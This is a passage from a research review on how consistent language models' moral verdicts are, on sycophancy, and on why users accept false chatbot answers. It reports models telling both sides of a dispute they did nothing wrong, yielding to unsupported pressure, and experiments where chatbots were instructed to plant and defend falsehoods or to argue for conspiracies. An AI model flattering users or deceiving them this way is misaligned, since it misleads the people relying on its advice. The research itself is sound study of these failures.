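Dilemmas with higher entropy, where a model's verdict varies more by chance, are also more likely to get a different verdict after small changes to how the story is presented. To keep the two measurements separate, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Their statistical model predicted a 15% to 25% chance of a flip at an entropy of 0.05, depending on the language model, and a 35% to 55% chance at 0.4.

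### Wording and viewpoint

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 variants of each post. Three made surface edits, which were removing a minor sentence, changing an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or adding such a detail. Two retold the story, one in the first person without the forum's slang and one in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The other six added a sentence meant to shift the blame. Gemini did not serve as a judge, because models may favor text they wrote.

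Two reviewers audited 100 of the variants. Both found the core conflict intact in every one, and each gave 94 an overall pass. However, one reviewer noted unintended changes in 19 variants, and the other noted them in eight.

| Model | Three repeats not all the same | Flips after a surface edit | Flips after a viewpoint rewrite | Flips after a persuasive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
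| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the flips after surface edits to chance, since the flip rate of 7.5% is no higher than the 8.3% of dilemmas on which repeated answers disagreed. But the 8.3% includes every dilemma on which any of three answers differed, while a flip is one new answer that differs from the majority verdict. If three answers split two to one on 8.3% of dilemmas, two picked at random would disagree only about 5.5% of the time. So surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose flip rate was nearly twice its rate of disagreement with itself.

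Rewriting a dilemma from a different viewpoint changed the model's verdict much more often, in 24.3% of cases. For about 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but changed after a change of viewpoint. About 55% of the verdict changes caused by viewpoint rewrites reversed whether the model blamed the narrator, so roughly 13% of all viewpoint rewrites changed the answer to the question the person had asked.

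"Viewpoint" is a slightly misleading name for this effect. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but the first-person version, which kept the original narrator, still flipped 21.3%. It changed the forum's slang, the closing question (now "Am I at fault?") and the labels the model had to choose from. The switch of narrator may account for only the six-point difference. The other flips show that a dispute can get a different verdict when someone retells it in plainer language and asks for the judgment in other words.

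Verdicts also flip most often in the hardest cases. Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts that blamed everyone 50.6%. The rate was 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. People probably ask for advice more often when the blame is unclear, so an average over all posts may understate how unstable the advice is for them.

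The phrasing of a question can also change the advice. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *PNAS* that language models show amplified versions of human biases in moral decisions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) cites two of them. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. The other is a yes-no framing effect that can reverse a decision. If one person asks whether to report a colleague and another asks whether to keep quiet, a model that leans toward "no" would advise the first against reporting and the second against keeping quiet.

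Irrelevant text can also shift a model's moral judgment. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a bad smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from a duty. They put a distractor before each moral question and measured how much the probabilities of the answers changed. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

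On dilemmas in which both options broke a moral rule, the texts moved the probability of choosing a given option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by 30 points. Unpleasant texts lowered that probability by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from the presence of extra text.

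In another test, the mood of the text affected how Gemma 3 4B judged everyday actions. Unpleasant texts raised the probability of "It's wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no text and by 53 points compared with a neutral one. On 250 Reddit disputes, the average shift was as large as 28 points, but its direction varied across models. Images had similar but generally weaker effects.

These are shifts in probability, so they cannot be compared directly with flip rates. If the probability of an answer falls from 95% to 75%, it is still the most likely answer, but the share of users who get the other answer rises from one in 20 to one in four. The largest shifts also came from models much smaller than those behind the main chatbots.

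### The format of the verdict

To test the effect of format, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 1,200 of the original and edited posts and varied how they asked for the verdict. In their standard format, they asked for the verdict first and then a paragraph of explanation. One alternative reversed that order. Another moved the instructions to the system message, a separate block of text that developers use to set up a chatbot. In the third, they gave the model only the story and used another model to sort the free-form reply into one of the five verdicts.

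Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. This fits models' tendency to continue in line with what they have already written. Explaining first also raised the share of verdicts assigning shared blame or no blame from 15.2% to 20.5%.

Moving the instructions without changing them changed 22.5% of verdicts overall, including 11% of Claude's and 39% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 was also the most stable of the four models when asked the same question again, so a model that answers a repeated question consistently can still change many of its verdicts when the instructions are moved.

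Across the whole sample, agreement between the structured formats was 67.6%, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Only 35.7% of cases matched across all three formats in the study.

Both figures need some care. The 35.7% appears to include the free-form replies, which were hard to sort. The model that sorted them agreed with one human rater on 48% of a validation sample and with another on 56%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 68%. On unedited posts, the three structured formats all gave the same verdict about 65% of the time. The sample of posts also contained equal numbers of four verdicts, so the other party was at fault in a quarter of cases, compared with 56% of all the original verdicts. These cases are the most stable, so the sample exaggerates how often format would matter for a typical post and does not settle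 whether format matters more than viewpoint.

The free-form replies still matter because they most resemble ordinary use, in which few people ask a chatbot to choose from five labels. A model that blames someone when choosing a label can mostly reassure the same person in conversation. Without labels, the share of replies that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies to unedited posts gave no verdict. Of the free-form flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed them. The sorting model matched human raters well on that simpler question, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the leniency.

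Small changes to a multiple-choice question have similar effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models' moral judgments match people's were untenable. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on morality, racism and sexism, then reversed the order of the answer options. Most models kept far fewer of their answers than they should have, with Qwen 2.5 7B keeping 19% on the sexism questionnaire.

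Reasoning for longer before answering does not reliably make a model's moral advice consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the format tests with four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. Verdicts agreed 38% of the time when the reasoning showed explicit rechecking in all three formats, compared with 76% when it showed none, probably because ambiguous dilemmas prompt both the rechecking and the flips.

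### Pressure and taking sides

Kim and Flanigan tested whether models yield more readily to pressure toward a reference answer than to pressure away from it. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options, one of which was the reference answer. Before the question, they placed a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most other respondents favored one of the options. The favored option was sometimes the reference answer and sometimes the other one. They ran this on nine models, including GPT-4o, and collected 972,000 responses across all versions of the experiment.

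With the most strongly worded notes, the average results were:

| Questions | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, models gave in to the note somewhat more often when it was right. On moral questions, whether the note was right made no difference. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish moral pressure toward a right answer from moral pressure toward a wrong one.

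But before any note appeared, the models' moral answers matched the reference answers only 50.3% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. If a model's answers are unrelated to the reference answers, "helpful" and "misleading" notes both simply contradict the model's answer, so the rates for the two would be equal. The symmetry may therefore be due more to this set of questions than to morality.

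The size of the effect does not depend on the reference answers. A note containing no argument reversed more than a third of moral answers on average, ranging from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to more than 60% for GPT-4o-mini. When Kim and Flanigan asked the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, the reversal rate for misleading notes rose from 37.1% to 50.7%. They examined 250 moral cases in which a model reasoned and then followed the note, and in 82% of them the model had included the note's claim in its reasoning. The notes came before the question, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a user argues with a chatbot over several turns.

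Chatbots may not side with users who insist that they are right. In one post used by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong replaced the closing question, three of the four blamed the narrator. Across all the posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a sentence reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

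Sycophancy is easier to see when a model judges the same dispute as told by each party. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from the same forum whose narrators readers had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. Eleven models judged both versions and could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong. On average, they judged that neither narrator was in the wrong in 48% of disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 65% for DeepSeek-V3.

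Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details, which could make the second narrator look more innocent. When Wang counted only the faithful pairs, the rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 66% for DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning seems to have helped here, unlike in Kim and Flanigan's experiment.

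Flattery is a less certain explanation for the double acquittals. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B. A model might clear both parties because it lacks evidence that the storyteller left out, or because it is lenient with everyone.

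*ELEPHANT* also scores replies for features such as emotional validation. *FIGS* (2026) argues that these scores count appropriate warmth as sycophancy, but notes that the two-sided test targets side-taking more directly.

More recent models still take both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 of the paired disputes, using both the consumer websites and the APIs, the connections that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes through the API but 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through the API. The instructions companies add to their consumer products may explain the differences, but the study could not establish the cause. Most of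 the figures in this area come from APIs, so they may be a poor guide to what users see.

Klem and Peters submitted each website question three times in fresh conversations. In 91.4% of cases, the model cleared both parties either in all three rounds or in none. So sampling explains little of the side-taking. A chatbot can answer each party consistently and still tell both of them that they did nothing wrong.

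### Which flips count as inconsistency

A flip is a moral inconsistency only if the edit left everything morally relevant unchanged. Some of the persuasive sentences add morally relevant information. If a narrator adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a sensible adviser may well judge the behavior more harshly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that the 10.8% flip rate for the persuasive sentences therefore includes both reasonable updating and susceptibility to rhetoric.

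A change of narrator can also change what a reader may reasonably infer. People telling their own story choose what to include, so a careful reader discounts their account somewhat, and has less reason to discount a neutral report. This could justify some of the flips in the third-person rewrites, but it doesn't fit the overall pattern very well. A reader who stopped discounting the account should blame the original narrator less often, but the viewpoint rewrites as a whole added blame 1,852 times and removed it 1,254 times. It also doesn't explain the flips in the first-person rewrites, which kept the same narrator and still changed about a fifth of verdicts.

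The flips caused by moving identical instructions are much harder to defend, because the move adds no fact about the dispute. Some of them would have happened if the same prompt had been repeated, which might explain a good part of Claude's 11% but cannot explain GPT-4.1's 39%. Shifts caused by answer labels, answer order or an irrelevant text are hard to defend for the same reason. So are cases where the model clears both people in a faithfully rewritten dispute, at least when it has to say whether each person was in the wrong and readers agreed that one of them was. A model that could answer in its own words might have told both that they shared the blame.

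People are inconsistent too, so a fair test would compare models with them. Jung and colleagues asked 150 Americans to answer their questionnaires in the original wording and in a paraphrase. Most of the 17 models were about as consistent as the people, so a modest flip rate after rewording is not unique to chatbots. Reversing the answer options is different, because earlier research found that it has little or no effect on people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder also found that the biases they measured were stronger in models than in people.

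A model that gives unstable verdicts may still have moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that 14 open models represent concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty as distinct internal patterns, in ways that match human judgments. Strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the models' answers in predictable directions. A model may distinguish these concerns well and still weigh them differently when the presentation of the question changes.

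A low flip rate can also hide a bias toward the user. The most stable verdict in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study was that the other party was at fault, which is also what most users would like to hear. A chatbot that always took the narrator's side would score perfectly on their test but fail Cheng and colleagues' test completely. Removing a bias may not improve a model's decisions, either. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so developers would have to decide which ones a model should keep.

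Even if every model were perfectly consistent, the advice would still depend on which one a person used. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models identical posts, pairs of models disagreed on the verdict 29% of the time on average, more often than a single model changed its verdict when someone rewrote the story.

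## Why users accept false answers

People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually don't know enough to judge whether the answer is correct. It is much easier for them to judge whether it is fluent, detailed, confident, long and relevant to the question.

Fluent, specific writing is some evidence that a human writer knows the subject, since someone who knows no chemistry would struggle to write three such paragraphs about sunscreen. A language model can produce such paragraphs whether or not its training covered the subject, even about the invented concepts in Jung and Gonen's tests.

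### Fluency, length and other cues

Some researchers who study these cues measure trust by asking people to rate a chatbot's credibility. Others measure belief by asking people how likely an answer is to be true, or measure behavior by recording what people do with the answer.

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested how a chatbot's fluency affects trust, using questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot's answers were either fluent or curt, and either correct or hallucinated. The university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that people rated an eloquent chatbot with false answers just as highly as a curt one with correct answers. The ratings measure trust, not what people came to believe about the book.

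Users may still have valued accuracy, even though the fluent, wrong chatbot tied with the curt, correct one. If fluency and correctness each add a fixed number of points to a chatbot's rating, the tie means that they added about the same number, so good style made up for false content. This is a problem for users because nearly all current chatbots are fluent, so fluency no longer helps anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

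The best evidence on length concerns belief. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on experiments in which people read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgments with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability that a model gave to its answer. They measured two gaps:

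- The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. If a model is 60% confident and its readers are 80% confident, the gap is 20 percentage points.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does.

People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones matters at least as much as overconfidence. A reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, when 80% of them are, is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which ones to reject.

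In the same experiments, Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, and both gaps narrowed. So people respond to how sure an answer sounds, and the default wording had left out useful information.

Detail is harder to study because good arguments also consist of specific claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Average belief rose substantially when the model argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People also rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against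 it, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

Costello and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models persuade by presenting large amounts of relevant evidence. False arguments can contain just as many specifics as true ones. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a Science News article on political persuasion experiments, includes the explanation that a chatbot pushed to supply ever more facts will run out of good ones and add weaker ones. Instructing models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to promote conspiracy theories, which suggests that misleading specifics had accounted for much of that power. But the researchers in the conspiracy experiments set out to mislead people, and they compared opposite arguments, not more and less detailed versions of the same one. Ordinary hallucinations don't all push a reader toward one conclusion,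 so they may change beliefs less.

A chatbot's answer also fits the user's exact question, which an encyclopedia article rarely does. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, argues this makes the answer seem tailored. Sundar and Maggie Liao found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Their experiment tested conversational style, so the effect of fit is Sundar's explanation, not a separate finding.

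A chatbot's friendly manner can affect whether people accept its answers, as well as how they rate it. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), warmth made participants more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether they used the tools depended largely on the person. Some participants always checked the answers and others never did.

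### What people did with planted errors

Ratings and estimates don't show how people behave when they have work to finish. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 participants from two universities a chatbot built on GPT-4 and secretly instructed it to include false information. If participants questioned an error, the chatbot repeated it and gave plausible reasons. Participants could also use a search engine, and a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

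The tasks allowed for three different ways of catching an error. Participants had 15 minutes for each attempt.

- For a survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They could judge its advice by common sense. The chatbot supported its wrong ranking with claims such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited.
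- For a summary, participants worked from a 700-word scientific article that they could compare with the chatbot's version. Its version contained 11 altered facts. In one, sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of particles.
- For a trip to Copenhagen, participants could search the web. The chatbot had 20 false claims to offer, including wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city.

For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final text. For the quiz, they used the difference between each person's two attempts:

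overreliance = ((S_with − S_without) − min) / (max − min)

S is the distance between a participant's ranking and an expert ranking, so a higher S is worse. S_with comes from the attempt with the chatbot and S_without from the attempt without it. The smallest difference between the two in the group (min) is scored 0, and the largest (max) is scored 1. A score of 0 therefore means that the chatbot harmed this person's ranking least, or helped it most, compared with the others. Someone who scores 0 may still have accepted some of its bad advice.

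To connect these scores with behavior, the researchers cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used an algorithm to group similar sequences of actions. Of 154 groups, they kept 54 whose average overreliance in one part of the data predicted overreliance in the rest. Eighteen of these had unusually high or low overreliance.

| Task | Behavior with high overreliance | Behavior with low overreliance |
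|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Survival quiz | A return to the chatbot's answer for each item ranked | One look at the chatbot's answer, then several items ranked without it |
| Summary | Broad scrolling, with a long passage pasted at the end | Small edits in specific places |

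Careful reading of the task at the start was also associated with low overreliance in the summary and trip-planning tasks, and it never appeared in a group with high overreliance. Several of the participants who read carefully said they had a rough idea of their answer before using the chatbot. Participants also asked for help differently. One with low overreliance asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might be useful, then ranked the items alone. Another, with high overreliance, asked for a ranked list and copied it.

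Nine participants in the quiz paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window, asked about its answer, and then adopted it. Trust alone doesn't explain this, because they doubted the answer enough to question it. But they put their questions to the same chatbot that had made the error. It had been instructed to defend its answers convincingly, which made the experiment harsher than ordinary use, where a model may correct itself when a user asks.

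Some of the link between copying and overreliance comes from how the researchers measured overreliance. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs into a travel plan copies every error in them, whether or not they believe the prices. A careful writer who produces less text will also keep fewer errors. The link still matters in practice, because readers of the finished document see the errors either way.

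The setting also encouraged reliance. Participants had to use the chatbot, their pay could fall if they didn't take the tasks seriously, and the researchers had set the difficulty so that people would need help to finish in time. The participants' average age was 22. The study is therefore good evidence about which behaviors accompany overreliance under time pressure, but weak evidence about how common overreliance is in daily life.

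### How often users question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from ordinary chatbot use, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared online, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations collected with users' consent.

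A language model sorted the users' messages. An exchange qualified if the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the user's reply engaged with it, which left 368,644 exchanges. The model then gave each reply one of three labels:

- "Checking" means asking for support or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
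- "Challenging" means disputing the answer or proposing a correction.
- "Accepting" means carrying on without visibly doing either. It doesn't require the user to express agreement.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers and carried on after the rest. Most of this checking is weaker than verification, because asking "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same model. Full Fact's testers saw one chatbot abandon a coherent answer when questioned repeatedly, so a changed answer isn't good evidence that the original was wrong.

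The answers often sounded as if they rested on evidence but seldom let users see it. Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report, while 1.33% contained a web address. A word-matching program found the appeals, and only about 67% of a small sample of its matches were correct. Applying that figure lowers the 31.9% to about 21.4%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address. Some links may have appeared on users' screens but been lost from the saved conversations, so the real gap could be smaller.

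Biswas and Lin also tested whether users questioned answers with certain features more often. For each feature, they calculated how many times higher the ratio of checking to accepting was when the feature was present, and did the same for the ratio of challenging to accepting. They adjusted for topic, model, answer length and the answer's position in the conversation. A value of 1.10 means the ratio was 10% higher when the feature was present, and a value of 1 means no difference.

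| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Appeal to outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refusal to provide something | 1.83 | 2.09 |

In real conversations, users challenged chatbots slightly more when the wording was confident, and the link between confident wording and checking was too small to distinguish from no effect. Users also questioned chatbots a little more when answers appealed to authority. In experiments, however, confident and well-presented answers win people over. The results may differ because an experimenter can change the wording and keep everything else the same, whereas outside experiments a chatbot may sound surest on the subjects that users like to argue about. A cue with a clear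 effect in an experiment may therefore not have the same effect in ordinary use.

The wording of an answer predicted very little about the user's reaction. A statistical model that used only features of the answers scored 0.551, on a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used the topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, which is better but still poor.

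A few conversations contained much of the questioning. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged answers in more than 70% of exchanges. These conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. Some of this difference may arise because people often discover faulty code by running it, but get no error message for a false sentence in an essay.

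A user who had just questioned one answer was also 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of that link disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, so some conversations involve more doubt throughout. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that some people always check and others never do. If the same is true of these users, the 28.7% average describes few of them, and those who never question answers are exposed to nearly every error they receive.

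Transcripts don't show what users do outside the chat. A user who looks up an answer, finds that it is right and moves on counts as accepting it, while one who returns with a correction counts as challenging it, though the transcript doesn't show where the correction came from. The data also leave out every answer that received no reply. Users may usually not reply to answers to quick factual questions, so the data could miss both the most trusting users and those who went straight to another source.

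The study also did not establish which answers were true, so the 71.3% acceptance rate is not a rate of overreliance. Many of the accepted answers were presumably right, and some of the challenges were presumably wrong. The language model's labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

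### When people distrust chatbots instead

A long line of research, however, suggests that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, and often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They called this algorithm aversion. People seemed to lose confidence faster after an algorithm's mistake than after a similar mistake by a person.

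Studies of health and science topics have also found that people are wary of chatbots. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested reactions to information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. In an experiment with 1,059 participants, people rated a scientist as more trustworthy than a chatbot. An earlier experiment with 508 participants found that a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data made no significant difference, so people seem to trust the chatbot less because it is a chatbot, not because they are warned about its weaknesses.

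In 2024 Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde reported in *Nature Medicine* that people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed AI had been involved in writing it.

But this wariness disappears when the answers aren't labelled. In 2025, Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that people who did not know who had written a set of medical answers rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. So people may think less of AI as a source of medical advice and still fail to notice when a particular answer is wrong.

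In the 2015 experiments, participants learned the true outcomes, so they knew how large the algorithm's errors were. Chatbot users get no such feedback about a hallucination, and those who never discover it have no new reason for distrust. The studies by Greussing and colleagues and Reis and colleagues drew attention to the source and compared AI with a human expert. Someone with nobody else to ask may be comparing a chatbot with no advice at all. Aversion is therefore more likely when people have seen a mistake or have an expert to turn to, and acceptance is more likely when the error is hidden and the chatbot's answer is the only one available.

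Researchers also assign people to read a chatbot's answer whether or not they would ever have asked for one. Outside experiments, the most distrustful people tend not to ask, so those who do are probably more willing than study participants to believe what they read. About a third of US adults use chatbots for health, so wariness hasn't kept people away from medical topics.

General distrust would protect users from some false answers, but it would also lead them to reject many right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times out of 100, and a wary user rejects 30 of the 100 answers without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, that user rejects 27 right answers and three wrong ones, and still accepts the other seven wrong ones.

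## How moral advice changes users' judgments

Users may accept a chatbot's moral advice as well as its factual claims. Researchers measure how often moral advice changes minds by giving people opposite advice about the same problem and comparing their judgments.

### Opposite advice on the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, starting a new conversation each time and varying the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

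A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents for a five-minute online experiment. Each person read one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, someone can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although either act would kill one person and save five.

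Participants read one of ChatGPT's answers before giving their own judgment. Some were told that the answer came from an AI chatbot, while others read the same text but were told only that it came from a "moral advisor". The study had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two stated sources and three versions of each answer. Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the responses of the 767 participants (41%) who could afterwards correctly identify both the advisor and the advice.

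| Stated source, bridge dilemma | Approve of pushing after advice for it | Approve of pushing after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

The advice decided which side the majority took in the bridge dilemma and also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma. Krügel and colleagues conclude that the effect was almost the same whether or not people knew that a chatbot had advised them. This fits the switch results but slightly understates the difference in the bridge dilemma, where the effect was 17 points smaller when people knew the advice came from ChatGPT. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

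The 38-point gap also sets a minimum on how many people's judgments depended on which answer they drew. Let a be the share who would approve of pushing only after advice for it, and b the share who would approve only after advice against it, out of contrariness. People who would approve either way appear in both percentages and cancel out, so:

a − b = 63% − 25% = 38%

The share whose judgment depends on the advice is a + b, which is at least a − b. So at least 38% of the participants analyzed would have judged differently if they had received the opposite answer. If the answer a user gets is random, so is the judgment these people reach. Krügel and colleagues did not measure how often ChatGPT gave each answer. They also varied their prompts, so some of its inconsistency may have come from the wording.

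When asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This figure alone doesn't show that people underestimate the advice's influence. Suppose 38 in 100 people follow whatever advice they get. If half the advice favors each side, about half of these people will get advice that matches what they would have thought anyway. Only about 19 in 100 will have changed their minds, and the other 81 can truthfully say they would have judged the same.

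Better evidence comes from how participants said they would have judged without the advice. Those who had read the case for the sacrifice were still more likely to say that they would have approved of it. If people could subtract the influence of the advice, the answers should have been similar whichever advice they had read. In the bridge dilemma with the moral advisor, the gap shrank but did not disappear. While 80% of participants said that they would have judged the same without advice, only 67% thought that the other participants would have, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

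### How far to trust the 38 points

Krügel and colleagues dropped 59% of the people they recruited. This could have enlarged the effect, since anyone who never read the advice could not have been influenced by it. If the advice had no effect on the people they dropped, and they dropped equal shares from both groups, the minimum effect falls from 38 in 100 to about 16 in 100 of everyone recruited (0.41 × 38).

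The other problem is harder to correct for. In the questionnaire that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) printed with an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, participants see the advice and make their own judgment before answering questions about the advice. A participant who had only skimmed the advice might assume that the advisor had agreed with them, and would then pass the test only when the advice happened to match their view.

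Suppose the advice has no effect, and 40 out of 100 people in each group approve of pushing. In each group, 40 people read carefully, and 16 of them approve. The other 60 skim and later assume that the advice matched their own judgment. Among people advised to push, the 40 careful readers and the 24 skimmers who approve pass the check on what the advice was, so 40 of the 64 who stay in the sample (62.5%) approve. Among people advised not to push, the 40 careful readers and the 36 skimmers who disapprove pass, so only 16 of the 76 who stay (21%) approve. The approval rates differ by 41 points even though the advice changed no one's judgment.

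These numbers are invented, and no evidence shows that participants behaved this way on such a scale. Krügel and colleagues also registered their exclusion rule in advance, so they did not pick it to suit the results, but it could still bias them. Their experiment is better evidence that moral advice has an effect than of how large the effect is.

The trolley problem is also an odd test case, because few people will ever face it and participants had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested a wider range of decisions in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's did, including on decisions that weren't moral judgments, but it did not affect every decision. It had especially little effect on judgments based on negative emotions.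 People who worried more about making wrong decisions followed advice from both ChatGPT and experts more readily, while trust in AI made no difference.

The answers are four years old. Krügel and colleagues later noted that ChatGPT had come to recognize the trolley problem reliably and no longer took a side on it. But chatbots still take sides in ordinary disputes, which are harder to recognize as moral dilemmas.

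### Advice with and without reasons

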